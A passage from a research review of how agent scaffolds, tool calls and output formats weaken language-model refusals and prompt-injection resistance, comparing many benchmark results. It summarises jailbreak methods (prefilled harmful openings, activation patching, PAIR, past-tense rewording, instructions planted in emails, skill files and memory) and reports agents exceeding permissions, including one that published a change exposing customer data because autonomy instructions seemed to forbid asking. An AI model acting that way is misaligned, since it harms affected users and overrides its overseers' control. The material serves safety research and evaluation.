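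To test whether the confusion affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file while it summarised a web page. The planted command was always the same, but the text around it varied, and some versions claimed that the command came from the user. The probe measured only the command. The success rate was 2% among the attempts where the command had the lowest user probability and 70% among those where it had the highest. The success rate of their own attack, which imitates a model's reasoning, similarly fell from 61% to 10% when they reworded the text so that it no longer sounded like reasoning.

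These experiments change the text, so they can't fully separate role confusion from other effects of the wording. A claim that the user wrote the command might raise the probe's reading and also persuade the model in some other way. The reading still predicted success among the versions that claimed to come from the user, which partly addresses this problem. A stronger test would steer the activations towards "user" or "tool" without changing the text.

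Ye and colleagues argue that models which resist ordinary injections have memorised what attacks look like rather than learned to track roles. That would explain why new attacks keep working on models with excellent benchmark scores. Their probes support the claim for the open models they examined, but they could not examine the internals of the closed ones.

The probes also suggest why rules deep in a long system prompt lose force. The probability of the system role fell steadily with distance from the start of the text, and inserting system tags did not raise it. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues saw in Llama 3 8B when they put general sentences ahead of the main instruction.

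### Refusals that depend on the first words of an answer

Research on older models had already suggested that refusal depends on position. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusals nearly always began with the same few words. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma 7B chat model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

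They compared each chat model with its base model, the version before safety training, on the same harmful answers. At each position in an answer, they calculated the KL divergence

D = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to token t, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so safety training had mostly changed how answers begin.

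The first words of a reply also had a large effect on the rest of it. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2% to 16% when the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal. When they supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer to the chat models, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the number of supplied tokens increased.

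Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, since people don't write example answers that start helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal gets little practice at recovering from a harmful opening. Training on examples that start harmfully and turn into refusals made the models more robust.

A function call could trigger the same weakness without an attacker. A refusal usually starts with a word such as "I", whereas a tool call starts with a special marker or a fixed piece of code. If a scaffold requires a call, the model cannot begin with its usual refusal, and once it has started the call, the most likely continuation is the rest of it.

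### Refusals that depend on the template

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the part of the template between the end of the user's message and the first word of the reply, in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same number of tokens. With harmful requests, many attention heads shifted their focus from the request to the template. In one head of Llama 3 8B, for example, the focus moved from the noun "tea" in a harmless request to the role word "assistant" in a harmful one.

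To test whether this mattered, they replaced some internal values from a harmful request with those from its harmless counterpart. Replacing values at the template tokens in a few heads moved the model strongly towards compliance, while replacing them at the request itself had much less effect. When they continued replacing the template values while the model wrote its answer, attack success rates were comparable to those of specialised attacks, although the harmful words were still in the prompt.

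Leong and colleagues conclude that models anchor safety in the template, but this does not necessarily mean that refusal depends on the particular markers. The template tokens come after the request, so their activations can already hold a summary of it, and replacing those activations would delete that summary. Other tokens in the same position might work equally well.

Removing the template tokens that follow the instruction is a more direct test. Zhao and colleagues observed that models refused far fewer harmful instructions without these tokens. But the size of this effect varies between models, as Budathoki and colleagues' results for Llama and Gemma show.

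Leong and colleagues also tried to make refusal less dependent on the template region. A harm probe from that region still worked on the words of the answer, so they used it to monitor the answer and steered the model towards refusal when the probe detected harm. Against one automated attack on Gemma 2 9B, this cut the attack's success rate from 94.3% to 11.9%.

### A newer test of required openings

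*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) studied an output format even stricter than a function call, in which the model must choose a letter. The paper tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Both models refused some of the questions when asked without the answer options, but almost never refused when they had to choose a letter.

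The instruction to reply with only a letter caused most of the change from refusing to answering. The researchers took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form and answered correctly in multiple-choice form. They estimated refusal from the probability that the reply would start with "I", because 99.5% of Llama's refusals started that way, compared with 1.7% of its other answers. With the question and options alone, this probability was about 0.5. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.05, whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user message. Saying only that the question was multiple-choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52.

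Models refuse multiple-choice questions less often partly because a model that obeys an instruction to write one letter can't write "I cannot". The activations suggest that something also changes before the model settles on a letter. In layer 11 of Llama, open questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The multiple-choice versions had a similarity of about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of harmless text. The correct letter became likely only later, in layers 15 to 18. The refusal signal therefore seems to have been weak from the start, rather than forming and then being suppressed when the model chose a letter.

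Epifantsev and colleagues nevertheless argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. As evidence, they disabled the ten attention heads that most strongly promoted answer letters. In Llama, this raised the probability of the refusal word from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads did almost nothing. The increase restored only a small part of the refusal seen without the format instruction. Most of the ten heads were also in layers 24 to 31, after the letter had already become likely. In Qwen, refusal did not return at all.

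A function call leaves a model more room to refuse than a single letter does. Many scaffolds let the model write text instead of a call, and some calls could carry a refusal in an argument, such as the text of a message. The letter experiment therefore shows how strongly a required opening can affect refusals, but it probably overstates the effect of ordinary tool use.

### What each explanation predicts

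| Explanation | Cases it fits best | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises harm but refuses less | harmful requests from users of an agent | requests that seem less harmful get through first |
| The model misjudges who is speaking | instructions planted in tool output | the style of the planted text matters more than its label |
| Refusal depends on position | required output formats, damaged templates | refusals return if the model can write freely before it acts |

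Misjudged roles probably don't explain why Rodríguez and colleagues' models refused less with tools, because the harmful request was always in the user's message. The other two explanations could both be right, since a higher threshold describes how refusal changes, and the pull of a function call's opening might be one cause of that change.

The existing data can't settle whether the opening of a function call lowers refusal. Refusal fell even when the models could see the tools but had instructions to answer in prose. That doesn't rule out the opening as a cause, because Rodríguez and colleagues counted function calls in that condition, so each lost refusal was a call that the model had made anyway. Takehi and colleagues' image tools, where the harmful output was ordinary text, lowered refusal much less. This fits the idea that the opening of a call matters, though the requests and models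 were different too.

An experiment could keep the tools visible but require the model to write a sentence of free text before any call. If refusal then returned to its level in conversation, the way the response opens would be the likely cause. If refusal stayed low, the tools would have to affect it in some other way.

All these measurements come from open models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, because outside researchers can't read the activations of closed ones. Rodríguez and colleagues also switched off reasoning where they could, whereas many current agents reason before they act. Probes can also pick up a prompt's format instead of the property they are meant to detect, which is a risk in this field because almost every comparison changes the format. Epifantsev and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Viliana Devbunova, which found that probes meant to detect whether a model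 is in a test mostly tracked the format of benchmark questions.

The measurements also do not show when in training the differences arise. Rodríguez and colleagues say the gap between conversation and tools could come from pretraining, instruction tuning, safety training, tool-use training, or some combination.

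## The same model in different agent frameworks

Developers usually build agents on a ready-made scaffold. Comparing whole scaffolds shows how much the choice of scaffold affects a model's safety, but not which part of the scaffold causes the effect. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) makes this comparison for agents that do scientific work.

They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first directly and then through five scaffolds. CACTUS and ChemToolAgent give a model chemistry tools, Biomni and STELLA are for biomedical research, and DrugAgent splits drug-discovery programming among several agents. Each system received every request three times. The table gives the ASR, where a request counts as a success if GPT-5.5 judged at least one of the three answers harmful.

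| ASR on plain requests, % | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| CACTUS | 4 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| ChemToolAgent | 20 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Biomni | 24 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| STELLA | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| DrugAgent | 72 | 50 | 28 | 4 |

DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's ASR by 70 percentage points but did not raise GPT-6-Luna's. STELLA never raised the ASR and twice lowered it by two points, a difference of one request each time. Those drops and most of the other small differences could be chance, but DrugAgent's effects on the first two models are far too large to be chance.

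Counting a case as harmful when any of its three answers is harmful makes the gaps look bigger. On average, 50.0% of GPT-5.2's individual answers were harmful in DrugAgent, compared with 1.3% in direct calls. That is a rise of about 49 points, rather than the 70 points found with the any-of-three measure.

Better answers from the scaffolds' chemistry tools can't be the main reason the ASR rose, because refusals fell as well. GPT-5.2 refused 98.7% of the time in direct calls, 84.0% in ChemToolAgent and 18.7% in DrugAgent. DrugAgent also cut the model's score on 50 graduate-level science questions from 62% to 28%. Since no chemist checked the harmful answers, some of them may have been wrong.

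### Are newer models more stable?

DrugAgent's effect shrinks steadily from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6-Luna. The refusal rates are evidence against taking this as a sign that newer models keep their safety better when the scaffold changes.

| Plain requests, average of three runs, % | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, direct call | 98.7 | 94.0 | 89.3 | 46.0 |
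| Refusal rate, DrugAgent | 18.7 | 39.3 | 25.3 | 8.7 |
| ASR, direct call | 1.3 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| ASR, DrugAgent | 50.0 | 40.0 | 14.7 | 1.3 |

GPT-6-Luna refused much less often in DrugAgent too, but its answers were almost never harmful. About nine in ten were counted as neither refusals nor harmful. These may have been incomplete, off the point or deliberately harmless. Some may also have been refusals in unusual wording, which the program used to detect refusals would miss because it searched for keywords. GPT-6-Luna scored 54% on the science questions in DrugAgent, well above GPT-5.2, which gave the most harmful answers, so general incompetence doesn't obviously explain the result.

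So GPT-6-Luna's refusal rate varied while its harmful output stayed stable. This matters if the low ASR depends on technical failures, because Lee and colleagues don't expect those failures to protect anyone for long as models improve. The trend is also based on only four models, and the last two belong to a separate "Luna" line, so the models in the table differ in more than age.

GPT-6-Luna refused 57% to 65% of plain requests in CACTUS, ChemToolAgent and Biomni, compared with 46% in direct calls.

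### When the attack adapts

Lee and colleagues also used PAIR, an automated attack that repeatedly rewords a request based on the target's answers. The next table gives its ASR.

| ASR under adaptive attack, % | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 56 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| CACTUS | 36 | 60 | 66 | 24 |
| ChemToolAgent | 76 | 60 | 42 | 26 |
| Biomni | 76 | 56 | 50 | 28 |
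| STELLA | 62 | 54 | 50 | 30 |
| DrugAgent | 58 | 38 | 28 | 8 |

GPT-5.5's attack success rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. STELLA added 52 points, although it had looked harmless with plain requests. The newest model, GPT-6-Luna, was less affected than GPT-5.5, but it was not as stable under attack as it was with plain requests.

The adaptive attack's 2% baseline for GPT-5.5 is suspiciously low, because simply putting the requests in the past tense succeeded on 26% of them in direct calls. The adaptive attack probably missed the model's weak points, and a better one would leave a smaller gap between the direct call and the scaffolds. Lee and colleagues ran each adaptive search only once because of the cost, so it is also unclear how much the results would vary between searches.

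Some scaffolds made models safer. CACTUS lowered GPT-5.2's ASR under adaptive attack from 56% to 36% and raised the model's refusal rate from 10% to 40%. On past-tense requests, CACTUS lowered the ASR of all four models by 6 to 14 points.

Lee and colleagues switched off parts of two scaffolds to look for a cause. With GPT-5.5, the full version of STELLA had an ASR of 54%, compared with 52% without external tools and 56% without memory. Biomni's ASR was 56% in full and 60% without tools. Removing tools had little effect here, although tool access explained much of the drop in refusal in the matched experiments described earlier. The scaffolds' instructions or the way they organise the work may matter more. But STELLA kept its code interpreter in every version, and removing one part can disrupt the rest, so Lee and colleagues treat these tests as exploratory.

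### An 8.6-point gap between three frameworks

The chemistry requests came from the user, whereas most other comparisons of scaffolds measure prompt injection. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 against prompt injection in three frameworks for personal assistants. OpenClaw is a popular open-source program that gives a model access to a person's files, email and other software. Nanobot is a lighter alternative, and NemoClaw is Nvidia's version of OpenClaw with extra security controls.

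The benchmark has 120 cases set in workplaces such as a law firm and a clinic. The planted text arrives through a skill file (a document of procedures for the agent), an email that seems to come from a colleague, or a web page. The researchers ran each case three times and used the majority outcome.

| ASR of Claude Sonnet 4.6, % | Skill file | Email | Web page | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0 | 45.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
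| NemoClaw | 58.3 | 58.3 | 20.8 | 45.8 |
| Nanobot | 50.0 | 62.5 | 33.3 | 48.6 |

The overall ASR differs by 8.6 points between OpenClaw and Nanobot. The most dangerous channel is skill files in OpenClaw and email in Nanobot. Wei and colleagues attribute these differences to the scaffold alone and say they confirm David Gringras's earlier finding that scaffolds affect measured safety, but they report no significance test of the 8.6-point gap.

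The standard error shows how much the gap might vary by chance. For two rates p₁ and p₂ from n₁ and n₂ independent cases, it is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With rates of 0.400 and 0.486 and 120 cases per framework, the standard error of the gap is 0.064, or 6.4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +21 points, which includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference between the frameworks. If both frameworks received the same cases, a paired test could be more precise, but it would need the result of each case.

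The true uncertainty may be larger, because some frameworks may have been tested on fewer cases than the paper implies. With 40 cases per channel, every rate should be a multiple of 2.5%, but 33.3%, 58.3% and 20.8% are not. All of the rates for Nanobot and NemoClaw fit 24 cases per channel, or 72 in total, although the paper's count of 2,520 runs implies 120. If Nanobot had 72 cases, the standard error would rise to 7.4 points. The benchmark has eight cases per channel in each of five workplaces, so 24 would match three workplaces. The frameworks would then also have faced different mixes of cases, and some workplaces were much easier to attack than others.

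The change in the order of channels is also uncertain. If there were 24 cases per channel, attacks through email succeeded in only three more cases than attacks through skill files in Nanobot. The choice of model had a clearer effect than the choice of framework, since the attack success rate in OpenClaw ranged from 40.0% for Sonnet to 75.0% for GPT-5.1.

### Four models that change places

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, found differences between frameworks that chance can't explain. It tested four models in the OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes frameworks. Each of the 128 cases combines a harmless job with an instruction planted in something the agent reads, such as a setup guide or a record of an earlier security incident. Each model ran every case three times in each framework.

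| ASR, % | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 |

GLM-5.2's ASR was more than four times as high in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. This 42-point gap is too large to be explained by sampling error, since its standard error would be about five points even if the repeated runs added no information. The judge, GPT-5.4, disagreed with fixed rules on about 10% of the answers checked, which is also too little to explain the gap. A developer choosing the safest of these models would pick GLM-5.2 after testing in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 after testing in either of the other two frameworks.

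All four models had a lower ASR in Nanobot than in OpenClaw. In the test by Wei and colleagues, however, Sonnet's ASR was higher in Nanobot. The two benchmarks used different attacks, models and framework versions, and the difference for Sonnet may be due to chance. These results don't establish that either framework is safer in general.

GLM-5.2 completed the user's task in 92.9% of runs in Nanobot and 95.3% in OpenClaw, so task failure does not explain why it was safer in Nanobot. It identified a security risk in 92.2% of runs in OpenClaw, so its higher attack success rate (ASR) there was not due to missing the danger. In Hermes, it pointed out a risk in only 61.9% of runs, but its ASR was less than half that in OpenClaw. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can recognise harm and still go ahead.

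In one pair of runs, GLM-5.2 released new login credentials in OpenClaw but rejected the same kind of request in Nanobot. Bai and colleagues think the scaffolds differ in how they show where text came from and what the user has authorised. That is plausible, but a few examples aren't enough to establish that this is why the model responded differently.

### Do stronger models depend more on the scaffold?

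*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in up to five coding scaffolds. The scaffolds were Mini-SWE-agent, which is a very simple loop, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and the open-source OpenCode and Pi. The 212 tasks contain risks such as a software package that steals credentials or a request to remove a login check. The user asks for the dangerous action in some tasks, and in others the danger is in a file or tool output.

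An agent that can't complete a task might look safe, so each task has a harmless version. Feng and colleagues count a task only if the agent completed the harmless version in all four attempts. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these tasks on which the agent caused harm in at least one of four runs. Programs check for the harm itself, for example by looking for stolen credentials on the receiving server.

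| ASR, % | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi | Range, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.7 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 89.4 | 94.4 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.4 | 89.8 | 88.2 | 81.0 | 85.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.4 | 73.2 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 75.8 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 47.8 | 51.9 | 42.8 | 46.9 | 44.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8 | 24.3 | 33.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4 | 70.4 | – | 66.5 | 64.1 | 6.3 |
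| GPT-5.6-Sol | 60.8 | 63.6 | – | 56.5 | 57.4 | 7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.2 | – | 52.8 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7 | – | 20.9 | 23.7 | 27.7 | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4 | 77.0 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 45.5 | 48.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 7.1 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the scaffold matters more for stronger models. They treat the first two models in the table as weak and the other nine as strong, and find that the strong models are more likely to cause harm in one scaffold but not in another on the same task.

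The overall rates only weakly support this conclusion. Six of the nine strong models varied less between scaffolds than Qwen3.5-27B did. The difference on individual tasks may be mostly a ceiling effect. Qwen3.5-4B caused harm on about 94% of tasks, so few tasks could come out differently in another scaffold. A model that fails on half of the tasks can vary much more. Still, no scaffold in this test made a weak model safe.

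Newer versions weren't consistently more stable either. The range narrowed from 14.4 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 7.8 in Opus 4.8, but widened from 8.7 in Qwen3.7-Max to 14.6 in Qwen3.8-Max. However, newer versions tended to be safer in every scaffold. The ASR fell by 34 to 45 points, depending on the scaffold, between Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, two models of the same size.

GLM-5.3 stands out, with an ASR of 28.4% in Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in Codex, although it completed 96.2% of the harmless twins in both. Many of the other gaps between frameworks are small enough to be due to chance. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the 7.1-point gap between OpenCode and Codex has a standard error of nearly five points if the two sets of results are independent.

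Eight of the nine models tested in both Codex and Pi had a higher ASR in Codex. One possible cause is Codex's system prompt, which tells the agent to "keep going until the query is completely resolved". Pi and Mini-SWE-agent have no such instruction. In one Codex run, Kimi-K3 noted that a change would expose customers' data and considered stopping, but it reasoned that its instructions to work autonomously ruled out asking for confirmation, and published the change. In another run with the same instructions, it decided that they didn't override safety and stopped.

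The scaffolds also used different model settings: Claude Code ran Opus 4.6 at high reasoning effort, while Mini-SWE-agent ran it with extended reasoning off. Claude Code's 12-point advantage may therefore come partly from reasoning rather than from its tools or instructions. Feng and colleagues count these settings as part of the scaffold, which is fair to users of the finished product but makes it harder to identify what caused the difference.

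### When the model changes along with the scaffold

Some rankings of scaffolds can't separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven agent programs on 328 delayed attacks. Each attack hides an instruction in something the agent keeps, such as its memory, and the paper tests whether the instruction takes effect during a later harmless task.

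The ASR was 4.0% for Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol, 1.3% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 13.4% for Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each program used its own vendor's model, so the ranking could reflect the models, the programs or how well each pair works together. In the same study, when the researchers kept Claude Code and changed only the model, the ASR ranged from 1.3% with Sonnet 4.6 to 54.3% with MiniMax M2.5.

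GPT-5.6-Sol allows a better comparison because it ran in three programs. Its ASR was 4.0% in Codex, 5.2% in OpenClaw and 16.9% in Claude Code, though OpenClaw couldn't run every case. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between Codex and Claude Code to the scaffold alone.

That difference may come from a compatibility problem. GPT models return their reasoning in encrypted form, and the program has to send it back with the next request so that the model can continue from it. Feng and colleagues checked 12 encrypted blocks and found that Claude Code included none of them in later requests. They therefore left GPT models in Claude Code out of their comparison, along with Claude models in Codex, which had a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues used an earlier version of Claude Code, but if it had the same fault, GPT-5.6-Sol was losing its reasoning at every step. The higher ASR would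 still matter to anyone using that combination, but it wouldn't show that Claude Code's instructions or tools are less safe.

In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) partly avoided confusing the effects of model and scaffold by running all six of their models in OpenClaw, on tasks that use imitations of services such as Gmail and Slack. The five models that completed the most tasks took unsafe actions in 7% to 23% of safety tests, and the more capable ones weren't consistently safer or less safe. These figures allow a fair comparison of the models, but only within OpenClaw. The study also ran models in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Comparing Claude in OpenClaw with Claude in Claude Code isolates the scaffold's effect, whereas comparing Claude Code with Codex changes the model too.

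### Refused by the model or blocked by the scaffold

The attack success rate (ASR) is the same whether a scaffold blocks an unsafe action or the model refuses to take it, which is why Yu and colleagues argued for counting attempted unsafe actions. When only the scaffold blocks the action, the user's safety depends on the scaffold's permissions, which someone may relax or which may not cover the next attack.

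Li and colleagues report that the OpenClaw scaffold, by default, lets an agent run only six shell commands without approval. They score each task by comparing the services' databases before and after it, so an attempted deletion that OpenClaw blocks would leave the databases unchanged and look the same as a refusal.

Feng and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity by turning off permission checks in Claude Code and Codex. Differences between these scaffolds in their test therefore come from the agent's choices or the model settings rather than from blocking. However, the results don't describe the products with their normal protections on.

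Zhang and colleagues also used the most permissive settings, but recorded how far each attack got. An attack might fail before the agent read the planted text, after the agent read it but wasn't influenced, or after the agent tried the unsafe action without success. OpenCode and Hermes had almost the same attack success rate, 10.1% and 10.8%, but attacks tended to fail at different stages. In OpenCode, they mostly stopped after the agent had read the text, while in Hermes more of them influenced the agent or led to an unsafe attempt before they stopped. The two programs ran different models, so this doesn't show which component stopped the attacks.

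Extra security controls don't necessarily lower the ASR. NemoClaw restricts network traffic and file access, yet Sonnet's ASR was 45.8% there and 40.0% in plain OpenClaw, a difference well within chance. Some attacks in that benchmark succeed by getting confidential data into a draft email the user asked for. Restrictions on files and networks may not prevent this, because the task requires the agent to write the draft.

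A scaffold can also let agents exceed their permissions when no one has made a harmful request. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested ten configurations of models and scaffolds, including three frameworks for teams of agents, on 210 tasks with harmless goals. Their audit, HarnessAudit, checks whether agents use forbidden tools, open the wrong records or pass on information they shouldn't share. Most violations involved accessing records and other resources or passing information between agents. These results don't measure refusal of harmful requests.

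### Scaffolds designed to improve safety

Developers can also add a scaffold to make a model safer. Khan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, tested a wrapper that adds safety instructions, marks outside documents as untrusted and replaces some risky answers with a refusal. The wrapper doesn't run a full agent loop, and the tool tasks in the tests were only text. Because the wrapper replaces some answers, some of its refusals come from software rather than the model.

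The first test compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without the wrapper on 150 items and found no significant difference. With the wrapper, successful prompt injections fell from 8.0% to zero, but harmful answers to direct requests rose from zero to 2.7%. The combined rate of unsafe behaviour was 1.8% in both conditions. Item by item, the wrapper fixed three errors and introduced two. This null result is only weak evidence that the wrapper has no effect, because the model rarely failed without it, which left little for a test of this size to detect.

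A later version of the wrapper, tested on new items with six models, did better on the two that were least safe without it. The rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 12.9% to 7.1% in MAI Code 1.1 Flash and from 10.2% to 3.6% in Gemma 4 31B. The other four models showed no significant change, including Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.3 Flash, whose rate rose slightly from 4.0% to 4.9%. The two significant results are uncertain because they were among 18 tests run without a correction for multiple testing.

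One of the wrapper's own instructions led models to complete more harmful tasks. If a keyword filter found nothing suspicious in a request, the wrapper added a message stating that there was no sign of harm and instructing the model to complete the task. The wrapper also added this message to harmful requests that Khan and colleagues had disguised so that the filter missed them. Of 25 harmful tool tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 0% without the wrapper and 16% with it, while MAI Code 1.1 Flash completed 12% without it and 28% with it. After Khan and colleagues reworded the message so that it no longer implied the request was safe, the rates fell to 0% and 8%, but models refused more of the harmless tool tasks.

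## How much of a measured difference comes from the measurement

A scaffold can raise or lower a safety score without making the model any more or less cautious, by changing the question that reaches the model or the form of the answer that the tester scores. Gringras (2026) studied these effects in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, using 60,112 scored answers from six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2.

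### Four benchmarks and three scaffolds

The models answered the same questions in a direct call and in three simple scaffolds:

- ReAct: the model alternates between reasoning and using tools for up to five rounds. The only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt itself, and the model used one in about a quarter of the runs.
- Critic: a second copy of the model checks the answer for unsafe, biased or false content, and the first copy may revise it once.
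- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into smaller ones, a separate "worker" call answers each, and a final call combines the answers.

Gringras preregistered the study by recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. This makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result.

Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes, TruthfulQA whether it repeats common falsehoods, and a set of sycophancy questions whether it gives in to an opinion the user has stated. Only the fourth benchmark, which combines XSTest and OR-Bench, concerns refusal. It has 125 harmful prompts that a model should refuse and 375 harmless ones that it should answer, and Gemini 3 Flash judged the replies.

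| | Direct call, % safe | ReAct, change in points | Critic, change | Map-reduce, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8 | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5 | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5 | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four pooled | 75.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

### Small on average, larger underneath

ReAct and the critic each lowered the pooled score by 0.8 points. Both drops are statistically significant. But Gringras had decided in advance that a difference of less than two points was too small to affect a deployment decision, and tested whether the effects were that small.

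An ordinary significance test can miss a difference because the sample is too small, so a non-significant result doesn't show that two conditions are the same. An equivalence test instead requires the 90% confidence interval of the difference to lie entirely inside a margin, here from −2 to +2 points. The interval was −1.2 to −0.3 for ReAct and −1.4 to −0.3 for the critic, so both passed. The 8.6-point gap that Wei and colleagues found between OpenClaw and Nanobot would fail both tests, because its interval includes zero and extends far beyond two points.

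Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models in the study. When Opus's results are excluded, the drop for map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points and the two small drops are no longer significant.

The pooled result is not a reliable guide to refusal, because it averages over larger effects in individual comparisons. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark passed the equivalence test. On the refusal benchmark, ReAct lowered the score by 5.2 points, with an interval of −6.4 to −4.1, entirely outside the equivalence margin.

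Even the refusal score is hard to interpret, because three quarters of its prompts are harmless. ReAct's drop could mean that models refused more harmless prompts, fewer harmful ones, or both. A scaffold can also look safer on this benchmark while making models refuse fewer prompts of both kinds, as map-reduce probably did. Under map-reduce, over-refusal fell by 13.7 points, which by itself would raise the score by about ten points if it applies to all the harmless prompts. The score rose by only about seven, so refusals of harmful prompts probably fell too. In Llama 4, they fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

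On BBQ, the critic caused the opposite problem. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose answer was in the passage, but rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on those where the right answer was "unknown". The critic had apparently made the models too cautious, which the benchmark counted as less safe. The wording of the instructions mattered more than the number of model calls. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only how strongly the instructions asked for a bias check. The strictest wording lowered BBQ accuracy in every model, by 2 to 22 points compared with no check, while the mildest changed it by less than four.

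An average over models can also hide large changes in individual models. Under map-reduce, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2% in Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% in Llama 4, but the average over five models barely changed (Gemini has no sycophancy results). Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions for 50.4% of the items, and Llama 4 did so for 25.8%. Both models were more sycophantic on those items. This may explain part of the difference between the models, but Gringras noticed the pattern afterwards, and the user's opinion may have been harder to resist on those items anyway.

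Gringras also calculates that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in the answers and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. Scaffolds may still matter, because their effects cancel out in this calculation when they go in opposite directions. The benchmarks' averages, by contrast, were bound to differ because the benchmarks define a safe answer in different ways.

### How map-reduce loses the answer options

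Much of map-reduce's 7.3-point drop occurs because each worker receives only its own sub-question, and the model usually leaves out the answer options when it writes the sub-questions. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, half of which started from a prompt with answer options. The options appeared in none of the prompts for the first worker, 3 of 148 for the second and 5 of 125 for the third. The workers therefore answered open questions, and the final call, which did receive the options, had to match their answers to an option.

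Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA with five models. Opus had given 189 safe answers in direct calls and 157 under map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186, recovering 29 of the 32 lost answers, or 91%. DeepSeek recovered 66% of its loss, Mistral 63% and GPT-5.2 40%. Llama 4 gave 158 safe answers in direct calls and 143 under map-reduce, with or without the options.

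The lost options are therefore a plausible cause of much of the drop in four models. Their share of the drop is uncertain, since the interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%. The new prompts also included an instruction for the workers to consider the options, which may have helped on its own. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause. When Gringras asked models to reason at length without splitting up the question, scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points.

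The drop affects anyone who sends multiple-choice questions through such a scaffold, but few agent users do. It is weak evidence of how map-reduce affects open-ended requests. Losing context could still affect refusal, because a worker that receives only one fragment of a harmful request may not detect the harm.

### The same question with and without options

A question's format can change a safety score even without a scaffold. Gringras wrote 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form and gave them to five models. The table includes MMLU, a test of general knowledge, for comparison.

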